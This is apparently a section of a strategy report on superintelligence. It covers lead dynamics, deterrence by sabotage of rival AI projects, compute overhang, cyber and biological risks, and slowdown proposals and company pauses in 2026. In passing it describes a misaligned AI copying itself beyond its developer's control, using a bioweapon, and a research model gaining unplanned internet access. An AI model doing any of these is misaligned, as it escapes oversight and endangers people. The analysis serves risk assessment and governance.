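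These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen for λₓ. The simulations draw λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in about 2,500 of the 4,000, a lead in AI quality reinforces itself by assumption. Roughly 78% of those reach a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Whether a lead becomes permanent in this model therefore depends mostly on whether AI speeds up the leader's research faster than its rivals can copy the results.

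The same assumption determines how much the follower can still do. If it waits until the leader is five times as rich, then does all it can to restrict the leader's chips and slow its hardware growth, it prevents a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. Acting earlier raises the 12% to about 25%.

Improvements may also spread between companies. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes AI research with a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. It compares how much each improvement helps produce further improvements with how much harder the next ones are to find. Progress amplifies itself if the number is above 1. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two equal labs has a number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. The number for the pair is

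0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1

The two labs could sustain an intelligence explosion only together. Then no company or country gets far ahead, so power is less concentrated. The takeoff might be harder to control, because no single developer could slow it down without the others noticing and benefiting. But it might be easier to stop, because if secrecy cut the gain from the other lab to 0.2, the total would fall to 0.9 and progress would no longer amplify itself.

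Sytsma's model assumes AI reliably does what its owners want, so it does not estimate the risk of an accident. It mainly concerns the risk of concentrated power, which would be extreme if one bloc were 100 times as rich as the other. But if governments believe a lead will become permanent, they have more to lose from a rival's success, and so more reason to race and to act against the leader before it is too late.

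### Deterrence by sabotage

A government could act by attacking the leader's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI work at Meta. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the principle that no country dares to start a nuclear war because the other side would retaliate.

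Their argument begins with a country whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may then be able to dominate everyone else. Either way, the country has a reason to stop the project. It could secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data center. A government that expects this response has little to gain from trying to get superintelligence alone.

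Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it more stable by saying in advance how they would respond to particular actions, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see what happens inside them. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

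That example also supports a skeptical view, since the United States did not attack and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government may find attacking another great power too dangerous, and its rival may know this.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has other weaknesses. Nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate against an attack that everyone can see. A government deterring superintelligence would have to act against research, which advances gradually and looks much like ordinary commercial work. Even METR, with its inside access, could only estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. A foreign intelligence service might notice such progress too late, or raise a false alarm that leads to an attack.

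Sabotage might also fail to delay the project for long. OpenAI and Anthropic use data centers in many places, and a company can keep copies of its models. Destroying one building would reduce the available computing power but not erase what researchers had learned. A country with few chips also has less to lose from a series of attacks on data centers than one with most of the world's supply.

If deterrence worked, it would reduce the chance that one country gains lasting control over the rest, but it would do little to stop a government or company from gaining too much power within its own country. It could lower the transition risk by discouraging reckless projects, but it would add the danger of war to the background hazard.

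Suppose that deterrence cuts the transition risk from 20% to 15% but adds a 1% yearly chance of a war that is just as bad. After *T* years, the chance of coming through both is

0.99ᵀ × 0.85

After about six years, this falls below 80%, the chance without deterrence. On these invented numbers, deterrence is worthwhile only if countries use the time to reach a safer agreement soon.

### Investors, suppliers and customers

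The company in *AI 2027* has practically unlimited money, and only the US government can make it slow down. Some critics of such scenarios argue that a real company could not act so freely, because it would need investors to pay for its chips, cloud companies to run them and customers to justify the expense. Each of these groups could demand some influence over what the company does.

The leading labs depend heavily on other companies. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic relied on six infrastructure partners, mostly under contracts it could not cancel, according to a confidential version of its prospectus. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, support from Microsoft, the company's main investor and supplier, helped him return within days. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini,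 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers, which would make it less dependent on cloud companies but require even more capital.

Serving customers also takes computing power that a lab could otherwise use for research. A lab that kept its best model for itself would have more chips for experiments, but it would lose income to competitors that sold theirs. A lab that did sell its best model, with several competitors less than a year behind, could not charge close to a programmer's salary for an AI programmer. On this argument, AI companies will earn less and automate their own research more slowly than *AI 2027* assumes.

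So far this has underestimated income. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The fall in share prices that autumn may make investors more demanding, but the companies had already contracted for a huge amount of computing power.

Those contracts may also push a company to go faster. With $70.7 billion due within a year, Anthropic cannot easily stop selling better models, even if it becomes worried about them. Investors would probably welcome precautions against an accident that would ruin the company, but they have less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect everyone else. The risk of catastrophe could therefore rise or fall.

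The effect on concentrated power is clearer. A lab that needs other companies' chips and money cannot easily seize power by itself. But a few cloud companies hold much of the influence it lacks, and five of them own most of the world's AI computing power. This restraint also works best before superintelligence exists. Afterwards, a lab might need outside money, customers or staff much less, although it would still need chips and electricity for some time.

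## Other technologies that arrive before or alongside it, 2025 and 2026

The good or harm a superintelligence could do depends partly on which other technologies already exist when it arrives. Writers in the early 2000s argued about whether AI or those technologies should come first. AI now helps researchers develop many of them, so a forecast of AI is also partly a forecast of new medicines, weapons and security tools.

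### Which changes come first

In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), the research group Forethought considers how AI might first transform the world. Its candidates include faster economic growth, faster medical research, mass unemployment, more centralized control of armies, and tools that change how people find information and make decisions. Early changes affect who has power and what tools people have when the later ones arrive. Forethought illustrates this with three possible paths to AGI:

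| Path | What happens before AGI | Preparation that looks useful |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI changes little until a breakthrough lets it improve very rapidly | Automating safety research and preparing a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI agents speed up many industries and most research, and many people lose their jobs | Learning to use huge amounts of AI labor well, and planning for governments that cannot keep up |
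| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people learn things, decide and coordinate | Plans that need large-scale coordination, and safeguards against AI that misleads people |

Forethought thinks that people who plan only for AGI are implicitly betting on the silent path, in which superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's. One reason for the bet is that AI may improve too quickly for other technologies to spread first. Forethought replies that technologies rarely advance in large jumps, so AI that falls short of AGI should already be able to change a lot. Adoption can also be quick. Smartphones and automated translation went from niche to very common in less than a decade, as Forethought points out in *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, an annotated version of the article. Some tools do not need many users. A few journalists could consult an AI forecasting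 system and pass its results on to everyone else, much as people get satellite data through weather forecasts.

The other reason for the bet is that work on the silent path might achieve more. Few other people would be preparing for it, the stakes would be extremely high, and the world would be easier to plan for because it would have changed so little. Forethought accepts that neglected work can have a large effect, but finds many of the proposed actions underwhelming, which it calls a subjective judgment. It also argues that people today have a special advantage in shaping the earliest changes, because they can predict those better, and later researchers and AI itself can work on the later ones.

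Events in 2026 strengthened the case for planning around a rapid arrival. AI seems to have sped up research at Anthropic considerably while having little effect on GDP or employment. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, even adoption that takes "less than a decade" will be too slow to transform most of the economy before then. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes something close to the silent path, with one company automating its own research before most other work has changed.

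About a billion people were using chatbots every week in late 2025, and voters have since turned against data centers. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin inside a company when AI is already a major political issue but governments have not yet adapted to it. In that case, it would help to have prepared for automating safety research and for governments falling behind.

Forethought also suggests changing the order in which technologies arrive, for example by speeding up tools that help people coordinate. This is a form of differential technological development, but it is harder to apply when one general-purpose model has both safe and dangerous uses. Paying a company to train a better forecasting model may also produce a model that is better at AI research. Funders can probably do more by building useful products from existing models and helping people adopt them.

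### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten, unless people agree to slow down. They use a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here *S* is the amount of research effort and *A* is the level of technology, while α is a constant. They set λ to 0.75, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β to 2.4, because new ideas get harder to find. Research effort has been growing by about 4% a year. In the long run, this gives technological growth of

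0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years the total increase is

21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

This is much less than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to provide. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches the effort of all human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in total. In their model, this produces more than 300 years of progress in ten years.

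Research also needs equipment and experiments, which AI cannot increase as easily. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore put the required increase in effort higher, at 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. They think AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest much better.

If many experiments have to be done one after another, each doubling of research effort might add only a fixed amount to the pace of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten million times as much effort would then make progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas did not get harder to find. They acknowledge that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear. Their conclusion therefore depends more on how far AI can avoid slow experiments than on the exact number of AI researchers.

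The faster decade would begin soon after AI matches human researchers, so most of its inventions might come after superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect superintelligence within about two years of automated coding. If they are right, then even if all technology advanced ten times as fast during those years, the world would make at most about twenty years' worth of progress at the ordinary rate before superintelligence arrived.

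AI could still change the order in which technologies arrive, because it would speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments least. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the current pace a dangerous technology is ten years away and a defense against it is eight years away. AI speeds up the dangerous technology tenfold, because most of the work is computation, but the defense only twofold, because it needs trials and factories. The dangerous technology would then arrive after one year and the defense after four.

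Nobody knows those speeds in advance, so a planner can't use them to fund the defense earlier. Faster progress would also give people less time to notice a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. The first test of an atomic bomb would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, though political leaders would still think at the usual speed.

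Faster invention would also raise the yearly background risk. If a century of ordinary inventions carries a total risk of 10%, that averages about 0.1% a year. If the same inventions arrive within ten years, the average rises to about 1% a year, even if none becomes more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years, though they note that richer societies tend to spend more on safety and fight fewer wars. Rapid economic growth might therefore make people more careful before the most dangerous technologies appear.

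Robots matter too, because they determine how much a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, could do without human help. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to build factories, power plants and more robots with little human labor. But they estimate humanoid robot production in early 2025 at perhaps 10,000 a year. A superintelligence that arrived in 2027 would probably need people to make its chips and keep its data centers running, at least at first.

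### Computer security

AI's effects so far are clearest in computer security. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that AI agents make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and said that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. Current attacks are easy to detect, although later tools may be stealthier.

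Before the rise, experts had seen a surge in known flaws but no matching increase in their exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). AI was also helping defenders. Large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

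The NCSC still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet reliable enough. An attacker can fail many times and try again, but a defensive system that makes a mistake may shut down the service it protects. The balance could change in the longer term, because attackers can no longer use a flaw once developers have fixed it and users have installed the update.

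The best models are also improving quickly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" on December 1 and advised organizations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet.

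AI companies have also found weaknesses that ordinary good practice would not fix. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods used on the internet. The flaws are mathematical, so they existed long before the models found them. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public but did not name the affected methods.

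Three days earlier, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), a joint statement by three US federal bodies had found no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. Both descriptions could be true if attackers cannot yet use the weaknesses but may soon rediscover them.

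The new weaknesses do not affect the US government's existing standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers, because it relies on different mathematics. Preparing for quantum computers therefore also protects against these weaknesses, but only in systems that have adopted the standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is also when AI research speeds up sharply in some forecasts. Many other organizations will probably take longer.

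More frequent cyberattacks raise the background hazard somewhat, mainly because hospitals, power networks and other essential services depend on computers. The larger effect is on the transition risk, because a hostile government that can break into an AI company may steal its best model and reduce the company's lead. A misaligned AI with the same hacking abilities might copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control. Fixing security flaws before such an AI exists would leave it fewer opportunities, so it matters whether defenders finish this work before superintelligence arrives.

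The cryptographic discoveries also affect the balance of power. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to them and will not publish the methods, which is a reasonable way to give defenders time. Meanwhile, the two companies and the officials they consult know things about the internet's security that nobody else does. If AI keeps producing discoveries that are too dangerous to publish, the leading companies' advantage may become much larger than it appears from their public models.

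### Biological weapons and defenses

Biological weapons could raise the background hazard much more than computer attacks could, because a pathogen can spread and kill on a huge scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster technological progress to reduce the expertise and resources needed to make biological weapons. In the worst case they consider, one release could kill most people on Earth unless there were strong defenses. Their warning is a forecast, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for AI-assisted computer attacks, which the NCSC has already observed.

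Biological knowledge also helps with defenses, but people must manufacture and install many of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiles of protective equipment, systems that detect new pathogens early, and far-UVC lamps, which disinfect indoor air with ultraviolet light. Governments can start on these measures before a specific threat appears, because they don't require knowing which pathogen it will be. But the measures also need factories, money and political support, which AI will speed up less than research.

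These defenses would reduce the background hazard by protecting against terrorists, states and natural pandemics. They could also reduce the transition risk, because a misaligned AI might use a biological weapon against people, as it does in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. Good defenses would remove one way such an AI could defeat humanity without first building an army of robots, though they would not make the AI safe. They are therefore a good investment whether superintelligence comes early or late, although an arrival in 2027 would leave little time to install them.

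### Medicine that lengthens life

Medical progress mostly affects individuals' background risk of death. If that risk averages 2.5% a year, about 78% of people alive today would survive a ten-year wait for superintelligence. If better medicine halved the risk, about 88% would. Medical progress would do little to change humanity's risk of extinction, so life extension makes waiting more attractive mainly on the person-affecting view.

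AI has already sped up parts of biology. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that researchers using older experimental methods at their usual rate would have needed about 80 years to match one year of its output. But doctors cannot tell from a predicted structure whether a drug is safe or effective, so developers still have to test it on people.

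Those tests limit how much medicine can change before superintelligence arrives. A treatment for aging would be especially slow to test, because its most important effects might take years to appear. Regulators cause further delays. In 2020, a key US meeting on the emergency approval of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its main trial results. If science were advancing ten times as fast, nearly ten months of ordinary progress would happen during such a delay.

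Treatments that greatly extend life are therefore unlikely to be in wide use if superintelligence arrives in the next few years. But people who expect such treatments could become more willing to wait for it, even before the treatments are available.

### What happened to nanotechnology and brain emulation

Neither of AI's early rivals as a route to superintelligence is close to overtaking it. In 2024 researchers published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and emulating a mind takes more than a map of its connections. Forethought now lists brain emulation among the changes AI may bring about, rather than as an alternative route to superintelligence. If emulation does arrive, AI will probably have done much of the research.

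Advanced nanotechnology also remains a proposal. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some version of it is possible, since living cells contain molecular machines that build proteins. Engineering such machines is one plausible route to more general nanotechnology, and AI that can design proteins should make this easier.

AI therefore seems likely to arrive before nanotechnology. Bostrom wanted that order in 2003, though hardly anyone chose it for his reasons. It avoids one danger that worried Yudkowsky, which was that developers would use enormously powerful nanocomputers to build AI by brute force. It also means that a misaligned superintelligence would at first have to work with ordinary factories and laboratories.

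The protection Bostrom expected from a well-behaved superintelligence is less certain. Weaker AI might help people develop dangerous nanotechnology before superintelligence arrives, or a superintelligence might develop it soon after arriving. If the two technologies arrive only a few months apart, humanity may have to deal with nanotechnology before it finds out whether it can trust the superintelligence.

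## What a deliberate slowdown does to the setting, 2023 to 2026

A company or government that deliberately delays AI also changes the conditions in which AI arrives. During the delay, chips improve, rivals may catch up, and researchers get more time to work on safety. Since 2023, people have argued about whether these side effects would make a slowdown dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both tried short slowdowns.

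### Altman's case for short timelines

In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out how the company planned to approach AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023) divided the possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff is slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI with a slow takeoff.

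Altman expected short timelines to make coordination easier and to leave "less of a compute overhang", which would slow the takeoff and give people more time to learn from working systems and adapt to them. Sandberg had made a similar argument in 2010, when hardware overhang was still a theoretical worry, but Altman ran a company that could act on the argument.

Readers disagreed about which of the two meanings of overhang he had in mind. If he meant computing power that is ready to use, there is more of it when timelines are very short. In early 2023, companies were spending far less on each training run than they could have, so if AGI had arrived that year, they could soon have built a much larger version.

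Altman's claim is correct if he meant the gap between the computing power the first AGI uses and the amount a more efficient program would need. Suppose the more efficient program needs one unit, and developers build the first AGI with all the computing power they can buy, which is 100 units in 2030 or 10,000 in 2040. When someone finds the more efficient program, the same chips can run 100 copies of it if the first AGI was built in 2030, or 10,000 if it was built in 2040.

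The reason AGI is late also matters. If developers work steadily and need ten years, they will probably have used as much computing power as they could afford throughout. If they instead stop for ten years and then resume, AGI may need only a small part of the chips that exist by then, so the danger from unused chips is much greater.

An early critic of Altman's post was willing to believe that short timelines could help coordination, but only if developers used the opportunity to coordinate. The critic thought releasing ChatGPT had instead brought AGI closer and intensified the race.

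In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book opposes developing superintelligence, reject the whole overhang argument. An AI that at first needs a large share of the world's computers might discover far more efficient algorithms and chips, and thousands of fast copies could soon follow. They see a lot of room for such gains, since a data center uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. If training is the bottleneck, the chips can run copies as soon as training ends. Building stronger AIs sooner also does little to solve the problem of giving them the right goals, which Soares thinks requires a long series of steps that people cannot do all at once.

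They add that Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware, which they take as proof that the argument was an excuse. The argument could still be sound even if he didn't act on it. But OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, which reduces the benefit he described, because more hardware could run more copies of an efficient program.

Altman also suggested in his post that leading projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models, and that slowing down together at critical moments would probably be important.

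### Whether a pause leads to a jump

Critics of a pause often argue that AI would leap forward when the pause ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* examines what this would require if a government restricted training. Hardware would have to keep improving during the restriction. The restriction would then have to end suddenly, or developers would have to find a way around it. Developers would also have to catch up with where they would have been without the restriction.

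On some assumptions the jump is enormous. Suppose that during a three-year pause chips become four times as good each year, algorithms improve at the same rate, and the largest training budget doubles annually. The next training run could then be larger, in effective compute, by a factor of

64 × 64 × 8 ≈ 33,000

All three numbers are doubtful. In Cotra's model, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy only 2.3 times as much computing after three years. Developers discover better algorithms partly by training large models. Investors may also be reluctant to keep doubling the budget for models that no one is allowed to build.

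The size of the jump depends on what governments stop. If they limit only the largest training runs, companies can keep improving algorithms on smaller ones, sell existing models and buy better chips. Under a ban on nearly all AI research, little except hardware would accumulate, but governments would find such a ban much harder to agree on and enforce.

Developers would also lack experience from smaller training runs. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better if the company did one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before. AI Impacts adds that AI progress supports further progress by speeding up research, earning money, attracting investors and talented staff, and producing useful data. A pause would weaken all of these effects, so AI is unlikely to catch up completely to where it would have been without the pause.

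The objection that a pause would end in a sudden jump weakens another common objection, that a leading company would lose its lead by pausing. If the company could catch up to where it would have been without the pause, it would make a sudden jump but keep most of its lead, whereas if it could only resume at its old speed, it would lose its lead but there would be no jump.

Even a partial jump could be harmful, because it would shorten the period when people can study very capable AI before it becomes dangerous. Take an example with invented numbers. Without a pause, the takeoff begins in one year and lasts two. With a three-year pause, it begins six months after the pause ends and lasts only one year because of the spare hardware. Superintelligence then arrives after four and a half years instead of three. If a year of takeoff is worth *v* ordinary years for safety work, the pause is better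 when

3.5 + v > 1 + 2v, so v < 2.5

Someone who thinks safety research is ten times as productive during the takeoff would reject this pause but should favor slowing down during the takeoff. Bostrom likewise prefers a late pause to an early one in his 2026 paper.

Governments can make a jump less likely by planning how a restriction will end. AI Impacts suggests gradually raising the limit on training, or having a system of audits and safety tests ready to replace it.

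### What happened with other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause that had an outside cause and was followed by a rapid return to the old trend because some important input had kept improving. The search found no good example.

The closest example was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while aircraft engines continued to improve. Jet engines were hard for private buyers to get until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they stalled again before quite reaching the old trend. Hardly anyone was spending much money on these cars, so they are a poor guide to what technology companies would do. The US Navy between the world wars came up as another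 possible partial case in a discussion of the article *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, but other countries' navies did not follow the same pattern.

AI Impacts offers several explanations for the lack of examples. Temporary bans tend to last or to leave stricter rules behind. In 1974 American scientists stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and when they resumed, they worked under stricter guidelines than before. Investors and talented people may also leave a field that a government has restricted. If the field was a major customer for some input, the makers of that input have less reason to improve it.

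A reader commenting at AI Impacts makes a good objection. Progress in most technologies is limited mainly by research on the technology itself, but progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not companies train stronger models.

That is less convincing now that AI companies and their suppliers buy so many of the most advanced chips. A pause would probably make some of the data centers planned in 2026 unprofitable. But there would still be demand for chips to run existing models, and those chips could switch to research on the day the pause ended. So I expect a pause on training would leave a substantial overhang, though much smaller than the calculation above suggests.

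### Proposals to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would make an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

Soon afterwards, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development. In response, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four measures the United States could adopt by itself:

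- Companies temporarily stop improving their best models, for instance because they must use all their computing power to serve customers.
- They use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish that research.
- They do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors estimate the risk from each company, and the government sets a maximum.

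Publishing the safety research is meant to discourage companies from using their safety allocation to make AI more capable. A regulator may be unable to detect this because safety work and capability work overlap so much. A company that did this would supply all the resources for the work, but its competitors would share the benefit because the results would be published.

In August the AI Futures Project considered the limit on risk the best option in principle, because it would slow companies down only when slowing down made them safer. The group supposed "for the sake of example" that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and have a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover. The limit might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If there were three companies, it would allow each an average risk of roughly 1% a month. For comparison, US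 aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

By November, the group preferred to limit computing power first. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power, with auditors verifying how companies use their chips. They estimated that starting the cap in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their illustration, a company currently uses 64% of its computing power for capability research. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as some models assume, cutting that share to 15% would make research about half as fast.

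### How long an agreement could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause by two rival countries. Gan takes the figures from the AI Futures Project's example but attributes the drop in risk from 75% to about 40% to a one-year pause. Gan treats these figures as illustrations, so the paper's results are no better as a forecast than the example.

In the model, the danger comes from having a capable AI in use and from training an even stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both. Each year of research multiplies the hazard at every later stage by about 0.36. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39, so a year's pause reduces the hazard of the takeoff to

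0.36 × 1.39 ≈ 0.50

This is equivalent to a 39% chance of catastrophe, and the small risk during the pause raises the total to about 40%. Gan chose the rate of safety learning to match the example's 40%, so the agreement is not evidence for either figure.

A country that pauses alone has only limited time. In the AI Futures Project's estimate, China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American methods. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy. If the follower's speed stayed constant apart from this, the time to catch up would be

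T = L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where *L* is the current lead and *u* is how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, relative to its own research. With a six-month lead and *u* at 3.9, the follower needs about 12 months.

If both countries pause, neither falls behind. Gan finds that the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 27% if both pause for 12 months, and 7% if both pause for 24 months. These results assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to protect itself. If the other country instead continues through its own takeoff, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

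The countries also have to trust the agreement. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's paused level. After two years it needs less than six, so the leader has less than half as long to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between their best models has not changed.

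Each country therefore needs better and better monitoring. Say that mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to a country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch cheating at a rate of *m* per month and have *w* months to do it, they miss it with probability e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

which means that *mw* must be at least 0.383. Inspectors need to catch only about a third of attempts, because a country that they do catch loses so much. Monitoring at rate *m* costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between restraint and a race.

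| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of restraint after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, restraint is worth less than racing, so the agreement is no longer worth keeping. Plan A would need the agreement to last five years.

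If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. If the countries also agree to do equal amounts of safety research, and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the limit moves to 25.5 months. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the limit falls to 10.9 months.

In Gan's model, an agreement to slow down lasts for less time when the rivals are more equal. Gan's main example assumes that the leader's research is more than seven times as fast as its rival's. When it is only two to four times as fast, the agreement lasts between 2.5 and 8 months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has a large enough lead to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage that becomes more useful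 as AI does more of the work. But research speed in Gan's model grows with the square root of computing power, so a ninefold advantage would make American research only three times as fast if both countries were equally efficient. Parrack's figure may be a good reason to expect the United States to win a race, but in this model it makes a lasting agreement harder than in Gan's main example.

The exact dates deserve little weight, because the payoffs are invented. When Gan calculates the payoffs from the 75% scenario's own risks, a race at the start is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Its threat to resume is therefore not credible, and an agreement works only between about months 6 and 10. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though in the main example a leader that ignored the cheating and resumed after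 36 months would still finish first.

Growing computing power can undermine a pause even if no jump follows it, because it leaves less time to respond to cheating. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast takeoff when an agreement ends. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would destroy chips if the agreement collapsed. Slowing the growth of computing power during the pause would address the same problem earlier.

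A slowdown by only one country can also raise the risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous and most useful for safety research. But in Gan's model, if the follower keeps racing, limiting the leader's monthly risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous. Devoting 5% of the leader's computing power to capability research and 25% to safety throughout the takeoff lowers that chance to 41%. The best time to slow down therefore depends on whether the rival slows down too.

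### The company pauses of 2026

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

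That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it.

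Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that those six weeks postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's researchers can continue developing algorithms, running smaller experiments and improving existing models. When the large run finally begins, it can use everything they learned in the meantime. The company mainly loses six weeks of having the new model's help. Suppose that model would make research 6% faster. Doing without it for 42 days then costs

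0.06 × 42 ≈ 2.5 days of research

This is only an illustration, since Lifland's estimate comes from a much larger model, but it shows why the same delay could matter more later. If each new AI model made research 50% faster, a six-week delay would set research back 21 days.

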